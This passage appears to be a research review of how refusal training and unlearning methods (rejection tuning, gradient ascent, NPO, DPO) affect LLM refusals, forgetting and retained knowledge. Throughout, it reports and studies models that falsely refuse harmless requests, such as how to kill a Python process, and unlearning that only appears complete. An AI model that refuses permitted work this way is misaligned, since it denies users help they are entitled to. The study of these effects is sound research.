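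| Word in the harmless request | No statements in training | Statements for this word | Statements for another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 to 0.86 |
| kill | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 to 0.86 |
| money | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| steal | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| shoot | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.88 to 0.90 |

Llama's compliance fell mainly on requests containing the word that had been paired with the statements. The harmless requests share this word with the harmful ones but not the intent, so the model must have linked the statements to something close to the word itself.

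The exception is *money*, for which compliance fell to 0.42 even when the statements belonged to another word. Some of the differences are also tiny, since 0.06 is only three requests. But in all four models and for all five words, compliance was lowest, or tied for lowest, when the statements belonged to that word.

### How the model chooses its first word

Kim and Kim also measured how certain the models were about the first token of their replies. The entropy of a probability distribution,

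H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

is zero when a single token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69.

| Llama-3.1-8B, average first-token entropy | Statement, then rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| Harmless lookalikes (XSTest) | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary requests (AlpacaEval) | 0.62 | 0.76 |

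The difference in entropy on harmful requests is almost guaranteed, because formulaic refusals share their openings and rationales don't. The harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are more informative. The model's average entropy on them was only 0.25. It would have been higher if the model had split its probability between refusing and answering, so most of its false refusals were probably made with high confidence.

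To find which parts of a prompt influenced this choice, the researchers replaced one token at a time with a neutral vector, measured how much the first-token entropy changed, and sorted the results by hand. After training on rationales alone, the influential parts of the prompt were meaningful in 78 of 79 XSTest cases. After training with statements, they were meaningful in 7, while 48 cases depended on isolated risky words and 24 on words with little content.

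These results fit the shortcut hypothesis, but sorting by hand involves some judgment. For example, in a question about how to kill a Python process, the word "kill" sounds risky but also carries much of the question's meaning.

### Why refusals spread to similar requests

A shortcut also depends on the requests. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied how training on a harmful prompt x affects the reply to another prompt x′. For a small step of size η toward the first token of a response y, the log-probabilities on x′ change by approximately

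Δ log p(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

G is the gradient with respect to the logits on the training prompt, which is q_i − 1[i = k] for token i, as in the earlier calculation. K measures how far the change carries over to x′. It has the same role as the dot product h · h′ but accounts for all the weights, not just the last layer's. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities.

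At any given step, changing the refusal text changes only G in this formula. It does not change K, the only term that depends on how closely the two prompts resemble each other, so part of what the model learns from a harmful prompt will still carry over to a harmless prompt that closely resembles it.

Lu and colleagues found that K between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes was high and barely changed during safety training. The probabilities of refusing the two kinds of prompt rose together. In one small model, the probability of refusing even a request to describe how hurricanes form reached about 10% partway through training. K would probably have fallen if safety training had taught the model to represent harmful requests as a distinct kind, so its stability is evidence for the shortcut hypothesis, though this evidence comes from one measure and only 75 prompts.

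Xue and colleagues call their harmless rewrites of harmful prompts refusal triggers. In the run that mixed refusals with ordinary answers, the model refused 71% of these triggers. Paraphrasing them without changing the people, objects or actions hardly lowered that rate. Dropping one of those elements lowered it to 64%, and rewriting the triggers freely lowered it to 45%. The model seems to have linked refusal to the harmless subject matter of the harmful requests more than to particular phrases.

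A new training run then used 248 requests based on the triggers, each paired with a helpful answer. The comparison run used about 22,000 ordinary requests from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Both runs used the same harmful prompts and refusals.

| Llama-3-8B without safety training, then after SFT | Before | Alpaca | Trigger-based requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
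| Refusals of school math problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Refusals of hard harmless lookalikes (OR-Bench) | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

A developer can prevent many false refusals without changing the refusal text, by showing the model harmless requests close to the harmful ones. The closeness matters, because refusals of everyday requests rose to 60% when the researchers used the freely rewritten triggers instead. The method made the model somewhat less safe, and refusals of harmless requests remained well above their original level on three of the five benchmarks. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so their count would miss a refusal that consists only of a rationale.

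### Rewriting a few influential responses

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested how much a few refusals in a large, varied dataset can affect a model's behavior. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more, to select the 1,600 examples out of 64,000 that should most strengthen safety refusals. They then retrained OLMo2-7B with those examples deleted, given double weight or given new responses. The new responses were either refusals, from a pool of 100, or eager promises to comply, from a pool of 20.

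| Change to 1,600 training examples | Safety score on harmful jailbreak prompts | Safety score on WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.616 |
| Double weight for influential examples | 0.779 | 0.600 |
| Deletion of influential examples | 0.784 | 0.639 |
| Refusals for influential examples | 0.880 | 0.634 |
| Refusals for random examples | 0.795 | 0.635 |
| Promises to comply for influential examples | 0.334 | 0.612 |
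| Promises to comply for random examples | 0.346 | 0.635 |

Changing how much the original responses counted did almost nothing, but replacing them had large effects in both directions. However, the same number of refusals from the same pool made hardly any difference when they answered random requests. Random requests have little in common that would set them apart from the 62,400 the model still learned to answer, so the model had no useful feature to link the refusals to. Promises to comply did spread from random requests to others, even without such a feature.

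The 100 refusals varied in wording, so this also suggests that variety doesn't stop refusal from generalizing. It is hard to tell whether it generalized to harmless requests. The XSTest score fell from 0.516 to 0.252, which Luo and colleagues interpret as false refusal. But it also fell to 0.252 when the influential examples had promises to comply, so the score can't be measuring only false refusal.

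### An explicit switch

If the first token of a formulaic refusal acts as a switch, developers could make the switch explicit and control it. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) had already done this in *Refusal Tokens*. They added two tokens to the vocabulary of Llama-3-8B, one to mark refusals and one to mark answers, and put the appropriate token at the start of each training response. The model then had to predict one of them before writing anything else. A developer could make the model refuse whenever its probability for the refusal token exceeded a chosen threshold.

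The token usually, but not always, matched the response that followed. In a test with about 1,380 questions, the model refused in 1,019 of the 1,048 cases where it produced the refusal token. After producing the answer token, it answered in 277 cases and refused in 46. Many of the mismatches after a refusal token involved requests for the model's personal opinion. The model explained that it had none, then summarized what others think.

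Lowering the threshold to 0.1 made the model refuse more of the questions it should refuse, but also raised false refusals from 13% to 23%. Separate tokens for different kinds of refusal gave finer control. Applying the threshold to only two of the five kinds raised the refusal rate from 85% to 90% for one and from 86% to 94% for the other, while false refusals stayed at about 12%.

Even with the explicit token, training still needed harmless examples similar to the refused requests. Jain and colleagues trained a model to decline questions about events after its training data ended. When trained on about 2,000 refusals and no similar questions that it could answer, the model also began to refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events prevented this, much as the trigger-based requests later did for safety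 refusals.

### False refusals and retained knowledge

A model that refuses to explain how to fix a pipe probably still has the knowledge to do so. Kim and Kim have good evidence that the wording of refusals can cause false refusals without any loss of knowledge. They reproduced the effect without training, so the model's weights and stored knowledge stayed the same. They put a few example exchanges in the prompt and changed only how the examples refused harmful requests. Llama complied with 52% of the harmless XSTest requests when the examples contained statements and rationales, and with 81% when they contained rationales alone.

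There is less evidence about how the wording of refusals affects the changes fine-tuning makes to the weights. Llama's average score on six tests of general ability was 54.1% after training with statements and rationales and 53.3% after training with rationales alone, so the difference in false refusals did not come with a broad difference in ability. But Kim and Kim did not try to recover the answers to the harmful requests that their models had learned to refuse. One kind of refusal could leave more of that knowledge intact than another, even if the compliance rates were the same.

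The WMDP scores from Luo and colleagues come closer to testing hazardous knowledge, because WMDP's multiple-choice questions leave little room for refusal. Across all the changes in the table, the safety score on jailbreak prompts ranged from 0.334 to 0.880, while the WMDP score stayed between 0.600 and 0.639. Refusal behavior therefore changed greatly, with little sign of change in what the model knew. But WMDP covers hazardous knowledge in general, not the specific requests the model newly refused, so the scores might not show a loss of knowledge limited to those requests.

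## Refusals in the model's own words and refusals with reasoning

A developer can take refusals from a person, another model, or the model being trained. The model can learn to decline from any of them. But training on a refusal the model would rarely write changes its probabilities more than training on one it might have written anyway, and the larger change seems to weaken its other abilities more.

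### Measuring the shift

Researchers often measure this change as KL(π₀ ‖ π), the KL divergence between the model's response distributions before (π₀) and after (π) fine-tuning. This measure weights each response by its original probability, so it is large when training makes the model's old responses unlikely.

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request in only three ways. One developer trains it on a refusal it already uses fairly often, and another trains it on a refusal it almost never uses.

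| Opening | Before training | After training on "I'm sorry" | After training on "Request denied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "I'm sorry" | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| "Request denied" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 1.69 | 3.42 |

Both trained models refuse 98% of the time, but the shift is twice as large in the model trained on the unfamiliar refusal. Making "Sure" unlikely contributes 2.04 to the shift in both models. Training on the unfamiliar refusal also replaces "I'm sorry", which was already a good refusal, and this adds another 1.43.

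The smallest shift that gives 98% refusals is 1.68, and it requires keeping the two refusals in their original ratio of 39 to 1. A developer can get that ratio by sampling many responses from the model and training only on those that refuse. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves a general version of this for the divergence in the opposite direction, showing that filtering a model's own responses by a pass-or-fail rule gives the closest distribution in which every response passes.

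### Shift and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues studied why reinforcement learning (RL) makes models forget less than SFT does. In RL, the model writes its own responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained with RL kept more of their old abilities than those trained with SFT.

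To look for the cause, the researchers trained a small network to recognize digits and clothing, then to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit was a correct label for an even image, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

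The strongest evidence comes from changing the training labels. The researchers calculated which fully correct labels would shift the small network least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model did about as well as RL. So the amount of forgetting depended on the text or labels, and SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL if a developer chooses them well.

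Later work supports the claim about the source of the text better than the claim about KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, and when it compared SFT on self-generated and external text, a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model kept more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model despite a larger divergence. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used another measure of shift and found two models that had shifted by almost the same amount. The model trained on a teacher's text retained 83% of its earlier performance, while the model that learned from the same teacher but wrote its own text retained 95%.

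Forgetting also depends on how closely the model that generated the training text matches the model being trained. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on text from a larger Qwen model, and the Gemma model forgot much more broadly. Individual tokens can also have a large effect on forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* almost eliminated it by leaving "confident conflicts" out of the loss, which are tokens where the model confidently predicts something other than the training text.

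### The safety tax

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer. Safety training can make them worse at mathematics and science, a side effect known as the safety tax. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this tax by having the model rewrite the safety data before it was trained on them.

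One of their datasets, DirectRefusal, has 1,000 harmful requests. In each example, the whole reasoning trace is "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The researchers had the target model restate each trace in its own words, then did the same with each refusal. When a rewrite was too long or commented on the rewriting task, they kept the original text. For a request about selling drugs, the new trace was "For safety, I must not answer this question."

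| s1.1-7B | Average reasoning accuracy | MATH500 accuracy | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 57.8% | 81.4% | 38.3% |
| Original refusals | 18.5% | 10.2% | 99.5% |
| Rewritten refusals | 48.7% | 65.6% | 96.3% |

Rewriting the refusals prevented about three quarters of the loss in reasoning accuracy that the original refusals caused, but lowered safety by three points. In a model with 32 billion parameters, reasoning accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original refusals and to 60.1% with the rewritten ones.

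Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to text that better fits the model's own distribution. However, the original trace was one fixed string repeated 1,000 times, so rewriting also added variety. Variety alone might have helped, and the experiment has no comparison with varied refusals from another writer. Their results on STAR-1, a dataset of long, varied traces by DeepSeek-R1, suggest that variety matters. Reasoning accuracy after training on STAR-1 was 40.7%, much better than with DirectRefusal, and rewriting raised it only to 44.1%.

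Their measure of distribution shift is also limited because it partly measures the damage itself. They compared the model's answers to mathematics problems before and after training, and found that accuracy was lower when the answers were less similar. But a model that has stopped reasoning about mathematics will both write different answers and get more of them wrong. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the shift on the new task and forgetting on other tasks.

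*ThinkSafe* (2026) compares refusals from different models without using the fixed string. It instructs a model to refuse harmful requests, filters the responses and trains the model on them without the instruction. When similar-sized models from different families were trained on each other's refusals, safety could improve, but reasoning consistently got worse. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning performance fell by 22.6 percentage points after training on refusals from a distilled DeepSeek model. The models may differ in how well they write refusals, but this is still better evidence than the fixed-string comparison that the source of the refusals matters.

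A refusal that a model has rephrased in its own words may still be very unlikely when the model is given only a harmful request, because the model wrote it from a prompt that contained an existing refusal and an instruction to rephrase it. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) makes a similar point about self-distilled data in general, which can look natural to people without matching the model's own distribution.

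### Self-written refusals near a boundary

Training a model on refusals in its own words can still make it refuse far too much. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer ordinary questions about politics. They generated about 40,000 harmful political prompts, instructed the model to refuse them, and used a classifier to check that it had.

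A single attempt produced no acceptable refusal for 20% of the prompts. Dropping those prompts would have removed the requests the model was least likely to refuse, so the researchers tried again with up to four levels of stronger instructions. This left 0.2% without a refusal. They then trained the model on the resulting refusals.

The model's refusal rate on harmful political prompts rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. On three general safety benchmarks, unsafe responses fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, even though all the training prompts were political. But the model also refused 74% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 2%.

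Adding harmless prompts with answers reduced this problem, especially when Qwen3-8B had written the answers itself. In models trained on refusals from the single-attempt method, the false refusal rate on XSTest was 15.2% with answers from an external dataset and 5.2% with Qwen3-8B's own answers. Unsafe responses increased slightly.

At each token of these answers, the training penalized any difference between the model's predictions and those of the reference model, instead of using the token itself as the target. The answers therefore only determined the contexts in which the two models had to agree. Self-written answers probably helped because they provided contexts that the model actually reaches when it answers. But the researchers had checked that the self-written answers complied with the request and had not checked the external ones, so who wrote the answers may not explain the whole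 difference.

For a more precise test, they made pairs of requests on the same political subject, one harmful and one harmless. Adding about 5,000 harmless requests of this kind to training cut false refusals on new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the harmful requests fell less, from 91.9% to 87.7%. Much of the improvement came from examples close to the boundary between harmful and harmless, as it did with the harmless rewrites that Xue and colleagues used. The main results cover one topic and one model.

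### Reasoning before the refusal

The rationales that Kim and Kim studied are part of the reply, but a reasoning trace comes before the reply and can affect whether the model refuses. The trace also complicates unlearning, because a model can reveal a fact in it and then reply that it doesn't know that fact.

*R-TOFU* tested three refusal targets on a reasoning model that had learned facts about invented authors. "Direct" replaces both the reasoning and the answer with "I don't know". "Answer" replaces only the answer and leaves the reasoning out of the loss. "Reasoned" uses a trace in which the model considers the question, expresses growing confusion and ends up uncertain.

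The overall score is the mean of three components, each from 0 to 1. Utility measures the quality of answers about real authors, world facts and the retain set. Answer forgetting measures how little the final answers resemble the correct ones, and reasoning forgetting does the same for the steps of the trace, partly with GPT-4o as a judge. These are the results when the model had to forget 1% of the data:

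| Target | Utility | Answer forgetting | Reasoning forgetting | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Answer | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Reasoned | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The targets differed greatly in ways the averages don't show. The Answer target removed almost all correct answers from the final replies but left them in the reasoning. The Reasoned target did best overall because it suppressed the correct answers in both places, even though it damaged utility the most. Its advantage shrank when the model had more to forget. When the model had to forget 10% of the data, the means were 0.39 for Direct, 0.33 for Answer and 0.40 for Reasoned.

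Adding reasoning to safety refusals can help a model recognize harmless requests. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, fine-tuned 15 pretrained models on 1,800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones, with or without a short reflection on the request before each refusal. With reflections written by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B complied with 96% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 64% without reflections. It still complied with none of the harmful ones, and its MMLU score stayed at 64%.

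When asked how to kill a Python process, a smaller model trained on refusals with reflections first called this "a programming-related operation" and then answered. After training without reflections, the same model refused. When only half of the training refusals had reflections, it first advised against killing the process but then tried to help.

Reflections from GPT-4 reduced false refusals more than reflections the models wrote themselves, so a model's own words aren't always the better choice. The reflections also differed in content. The examples that guided the pretrained models mostly restated a request, while GPT-4 received a refusal and added reasoning to it. Good reasoning may matter more than familiar wording for teaching a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

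Other results on reasoning are mixed. In *ThinkSafe*, removing the safety reasoning from an 8-billion-parameter model's training text raised its average rate of unsafe responses from 19.1% to 33.7% and lowered its reasoning accuracy from 67.6% to 64.1%. But *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that a model trained on STAR-1's long reasoning traces refused 36.4% of harmless XSTest requests, up from 1.6% before that training.

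Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, used reasoning to specify what a model should forget. For each example in the forget set, a DeepSeek model wrote a trace explaining why the content was off limits, then a refusal that offered other topics. They trained the target model with SFT on this text and a gradient-ascent loss that lowered the probability of the original content.

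When the researchers removed the reasoning traces, the model refused almost everything. After training to forget hazardous biology, it replied to a question about a term in Tendai Buddhism by declining to discuss pathogens. On general questions, a judge model rated its answers 0.15 out of 10 for specificity, down from 2.56 with the traces. The unlearning rating rose from 7.0 to 9.0 because the model's refusals also covered the questions it was meant to refuse.

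The traces also made the model's refusals depend on how the developer described the forbidden subject. The model correctly dated the first iPhone to 2007 when the description was "author profile", but refused when it was "personal information", reasoning that the date might be personal information about a product.

### Less damage and retained knowledge

A refusal method that does less damage may also leave more of the unwanted knowledge in place, which would be a drawback for unlearning. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the loss of unrelated abilities, but a model that stays close to its original probabilities seems likely to also keep the answers to refused requests. No experiment here compares how much unwanted knowledge remains after training on self-written versus external refusals.

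The results of Xie and colleagues give some indication of how much refusal training changes a model internally. Training on just ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the model's safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, and they conclude that the training activates safety knowledge the model already has. Ten refusals could hardly have removed everything harmful that the model knew. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the safety score was 91.2% after training on the rewritten refusals and 98.8% after training on the originals. This could mean that the rewritten refusals changed the model less internally, or that they produced a weaker habit of refusing.

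Better-calibrated refusals are not evidence that fine-tuning removed knowledge either. Si and colleagues improved calibration in released chat models without any training, by asking the models to explain the request before answering. Gemma-7B then complied with 68% of harmless XSTest requests instead of 52%, though its stored knowledge cannot have changed.

SFT teaches a model to write reasoning that ends in "I don't know" whether or not it could still find the answer. Such reasoning looks more convincing than a bare refusal because the model seems to search for the fact and fail. The traces behind *R-TOFU*'s Reasoned target, however, came from a prompt that asked for simulated confusion. With the Direct target, *R-TOFU* found that forgetting looked complete after four rounds of training, but forcing the model to skip its reasoning still brought back much of the supposedly forgotten content.

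Some traces from Liao and colleagues' models clearly repeat wording learned in training. When asked how to tell whether the bacteria contaminating a cell culture were *Clostridium*, the model reasoned that "the paper" discussed the bacterium and that it should avoid mentioning this, although the question included no paper. The phrase probably came from the scientific texts among the training examples. In another trace, the model described a one-line question about viruses as a detailed scientific text from the user. These traces show that the model recognized the subject, but they are poor evidence of what it could or couldn't have said about it.

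Liao and colleagues argue that learning a new way to respond doesn't remove the original knowledge, which is why they added the gradient-ascent loss. Without it, the judge's average rating of unlearning on hazardous biology fell from 7.0 to about 3.0. The full method scored 0.67 on WMDP's biology questions. This score seems to be one minus accuracy, since that would put the 0.76 for gradient ascent alone near chance. If so, the model trained with the full method answered about 33% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. This low accuracy is better evidence of lost knowledge than a refusal, but it may be mostly due to the gradient-ascent loss.

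## Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Gradient ascent (GA) trains a model to stop giving an old answer without showing it a new one. The model then outputs whatever else it already gave a high probability. That may be a wrong answer, a paraphrase of the old one or, after enough training, gibberish. Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows this process, but it doesn't supply a replacement answer either.

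### How gradient ascent moves the probabilities

For a question x from the forget set with old answer y, GA minimizes

L_GA = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Gradient ascent uses the SFT loss for the old answer with the sign reversed, which also reverses the gradient at each token. With a step size of 1, the logit of the unwanted token k falls by 1 − q_k, and the logit of every other token i rises by q_i. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient is still 2(1 − q_k), so it is small while the model gives the old answer's tokens high probability and approaches its maximum of 2 as that probability falls toward zero.

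Here is the earlier example about the capital of France, with GA on "Paris" in place of training on a refusal:

| Steps taken | "Paris" | "Lyon" | Refusal | Size of next gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 1.76 |
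| 10 | 0.003 | 0.994 | 0.002 | 1.99 |

The first step hardly changes anything, but the gradient grows as "Paris" becomes less likely, and it never fades. After ten steps, the probability of "Paris" is almost zero, yet each further step still lowers its logit by nearly 1. In rejection tuning, the gradient instead began at 1.98 and shrank as the refusal became more likely.

Nearly all the freed probability goes to "Lyon", because each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. The refusal's logit also rises, but so much more slowly that its probability peaks at 0.02 and then falls to 0.002. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that a GA step on one token always raises the probability of the most likely alternative. The effect is stronger when the unwanted token is already unlikely. A model that rarely says "I don't know"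 is therefore unlikely to learn to say it from GA.

GA also changes the ranking of the answers, which rejection tuning could not do in this example. "Lyon" overtakes "Paris" by the seventh step, and after eleven steps "Paris" is the least likely of the three tokens, so ruling out the refusal would no longer recover the correct answer.

In longer answers, GA trains the model at positions that rejection tuning does not. If the old answer is "Angelina Miller's year of birth is 1989", GA lowers the probability of "1989" after the exact words that Hu and colleagues supplied to recover the year. But it also lowers the probability of "year", "of" and "is", which the model needs for other text.

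### Collapse and the retain loss

As with rejection tuning, each gradient ascent step on the question about France also changes the logits on similar prompts. In rejection tuning these changes shrink as the model becomes certain of the refusal, but under gradient ascent they keep accumulating for as long as training lasts.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) called the result catastrophic collapse. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget some of the invented authors in TOFU and compared it with a model retrained without those authors. Their measure of forgetting, forget quality, is the p-value of a test for a difference between the two models' outputs. They counted a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting because the test then found no significant difference between the models.

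When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality under GA peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped sharply. This score can drop even though the old answers stay forgotten, because a model that writes gibberish doesn't resemble one retrained without that data. Developers can stop GA before the collapse, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern in when to stop.

The problem persists in newer models. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) planted facts in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and applied GA. After the shortest run, the model still gave about 87% of the planted facts. In runs at least four times as long, it scored zero on all 360 probes, in both its reasoning and its answers. The paper treats those zeros as collapse, so they are weak evidence that the model forgot those particular facts.

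GA does not simply undo the original training. The original training passed through many intermediate versions of the weights and learned from all the data together, while GA starts from the final weights and follows the gradient of the forget set alone. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also concludes that GA is not the inverse of training, and warns that apparent forgetting may be a redistribution of probability instead of removal. In that case, further training could recover the fact.

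Developers usually add a retain loss, which is ordinary SFT on the retain set:

L = L_GA + λ L_retain

Here λ is the weight on the retain loss. When GA damages the model's answers to retained questions, the retain loss rises and its gradient counteracts the damage. This helps most on prompts that resemble the retain set, but it does not weaken GA's gradient on the old answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GA with a retain loss still collapsed.

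Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, tried to stabilize GA by training on normal answers alongside each forgotten one. On TOFU, they took these answers from the retained examples most similar to the forgotten one, or used safe replies such as "I don't know" when nothing was similar enough. With OPT-2.7B, forget quality rose from 0.05 under plain GA to 0.40 at the best setting, while the overlap between the model's replies and the right answers on the retain set fell from 0.64 to 0.59. With Llama-2-7B, no setting improved on GA's forget quality of 0.007.

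Their gradient ascent baseline also shows that collapse is not inevitable. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget only 1% of the data, its general utility score fell from 0.62 to 0.60, but it had hardly forgotten anything by the test's standard.

### From DPO to NPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one dispreferred. For unlearning, the preferred response can be "I don't know" and the dispreferred one the old answer. Let r_w be the probability of the preferred response divided by its probability under the reference model, the frozen copy from before training, and let r_l be the same ratio for the dispreferred response. The loss for one pair is

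L_DPO = −(1/b) log σ(b log r_w − b log r_l), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

where b is a strength parameter. Differentiating shows that DPO raises the log-probability of the refusal and lowers that of the old answer, both with the weight

r_l^b / (r_w^b + r_l^b)

This weight starts at 0.5 and fades as the refusal gains on the old answer.

If "Paris" and the refusal are single tokens, the DPO gradient raises the refusal's logit and lowers that of "Paris" by equal amounts, and it does not change the logit of "Lyon". After both logits have moved by 3, the refusal has a probability of 0.60, "Lyon" 0.27 and "Paris" 0.13. With b = 0.5, the weight is then only 0.05. DPO therefore makes the refusal the most likely answer, as rejection tuning does, and pushes "Paris" below "Lyon", as GA does.

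With longer responses, the weight can shrink before the refusal has become likely. If the harmful answer falls to a ten-thousandth of its original probability and the refusal doesn't become more likely, the weight is about 0.01 with b = 0.5. DPO then almost stops before the model has learned to refuse. An objective called DOOR avoids this problem by using separate terms to train the refusal and suppress the harmful answer.

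Zhang and colleagues obtained NPO by removing the preferred response from DPO. Dropping r_w, writing r for r_l and doubling the scale gives

L_NPO = −(2/b) log σ(−b log r) = (2/b) log(1 + r^b)

The derivative of this loss with respect to the log-probability of the old answer is

2r^b / (1 + r^b)

For GA, the same derivative is always 1. So the NPO gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by a weight that depends on how far the old answer has fallen. With b = 0.5:

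- At r = 1, before any training, the weight is 1.
- At r = 0.1, it is about 0.48.
- At r = 0.000001, it is about 0.002.

A smaller b makes the weight fade more slowly. With b = 0.1, the weight is still about 0.40 when the old answer's probability has fallen to a millionth of its original value. As b approaches zero, NPO turns into GA.

Under GA, once the old answer is unlikely, each further tenfold drop in its probability takes about the same number of steps. Under NPO with b = 0.5, each tenfold drop takes about three times as many steps as the one before. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier with nearly unrelated forget examples. The distance its weights move grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only logarithmically under NPO.

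In the experiments on TOFU, only NPO and its variants reached a forget quality above 0.05 when the model had to forget 5% of the authors. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss did so while preserving most of the model's utility. With this method, the model could forget half of the authors when the retain loss was weighted 5 times as heavily as the NPO loss, and 90% with a weight of 12.

The retain loss also improved forgetting, which surprised the researchers. Forget quality rose as they increased its weight from 0 to 2, then fell as they increased it to 5. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, much as a retrained model would.

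NPO has its own problems because it measures progress only against the reference model. Suppose one old answer starts at a probability of 0.9 and another at 0.001. When each has fallen to a tenth of its original value, both get a weight of 0.48, although the model still gives the first answer 9% of the time and almost never gives the second. *Simplicity Prevails* calls this reference model bias and proposes SimNPO, a variant without the reference model. It also points out that NPO's weights do little to smooth the gradient early in training, because they all start at 1, which makes the first step of NPO the same as a step of GA.

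The table compares what the four losses contain and what models tend to say after training on them.

| Method | Wanted text | Unwanted text | When the pressure stops | What the model says afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | "I don't know" | None | As the refusal nears certainty | The refusal, sometimes to ordinary questions too |
| DPO | "I don't know" | Old answer | Fades as the refusal gains on the old answer | Mostly refusals, sometimes to ordinary questions too |
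| GA | None | Old answer | Never | A likely alternative, then gibberish |
| NPO | None | Old answer | Fades as the old answer becomes unlikely | A fluent wrong answer or a paraphrase, but sometimes repeated symbols |

### Where the probability goes

At a single token, NPO only rescales the GA gradient. With small steps, it therefore moves the probabilities of "Paris", "Lyon" and the refusal along the same path as GA, but more and more slowly. This makes collapse less likely, but "Lyon" still gets most of the freed probability.

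In effect, "Lyon" becomes a target that nobody wrote. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, since revised as *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, examined whether real negative training moves toward such a target. Their method, endpoint probing, uses the finished model's replies to held-out prompts as endpoints. At each saved stage of training, they compute

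δ = ∇L_end · ∇L

where L is the training loss and L_end is the SFT loss on the endpoints. If δ is positive, the next small step makes the model's eventual replies more likely.

Two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, were trained with NPO for 70 steps to forget 5% of TOFU. At every checkpoint, δ was positive, so NPO pushed the models toward their eventual replies from early on, even though its loss contains only text to avoid.

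This test is somewhat circular, because the endpoints are by definition where training ended. But a positive result isn't guaranteed. For two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, the overall score stayed close to zero, and the part of the loss that lowers probabilities pointed away from the endpoints. The NPO result is therefore decent evidence that purely negative training has a stable direction, but it doesn't show whether that direction leads to good replies.

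DPO behaved differently when Wang and colleagues trained models on general preference data. On prompts like those in training, the preferred responses drove the models toward the endpoints, and the dispreferred ones had no clear effect of this kind. On related prompts from another dataset, the dispreferred responses drove this movement instead later in training. If the same holds for refusals, the wording of the refusal would matter most for questions close to the forget set, but the experiments didn't use refusals as the preferred responses.

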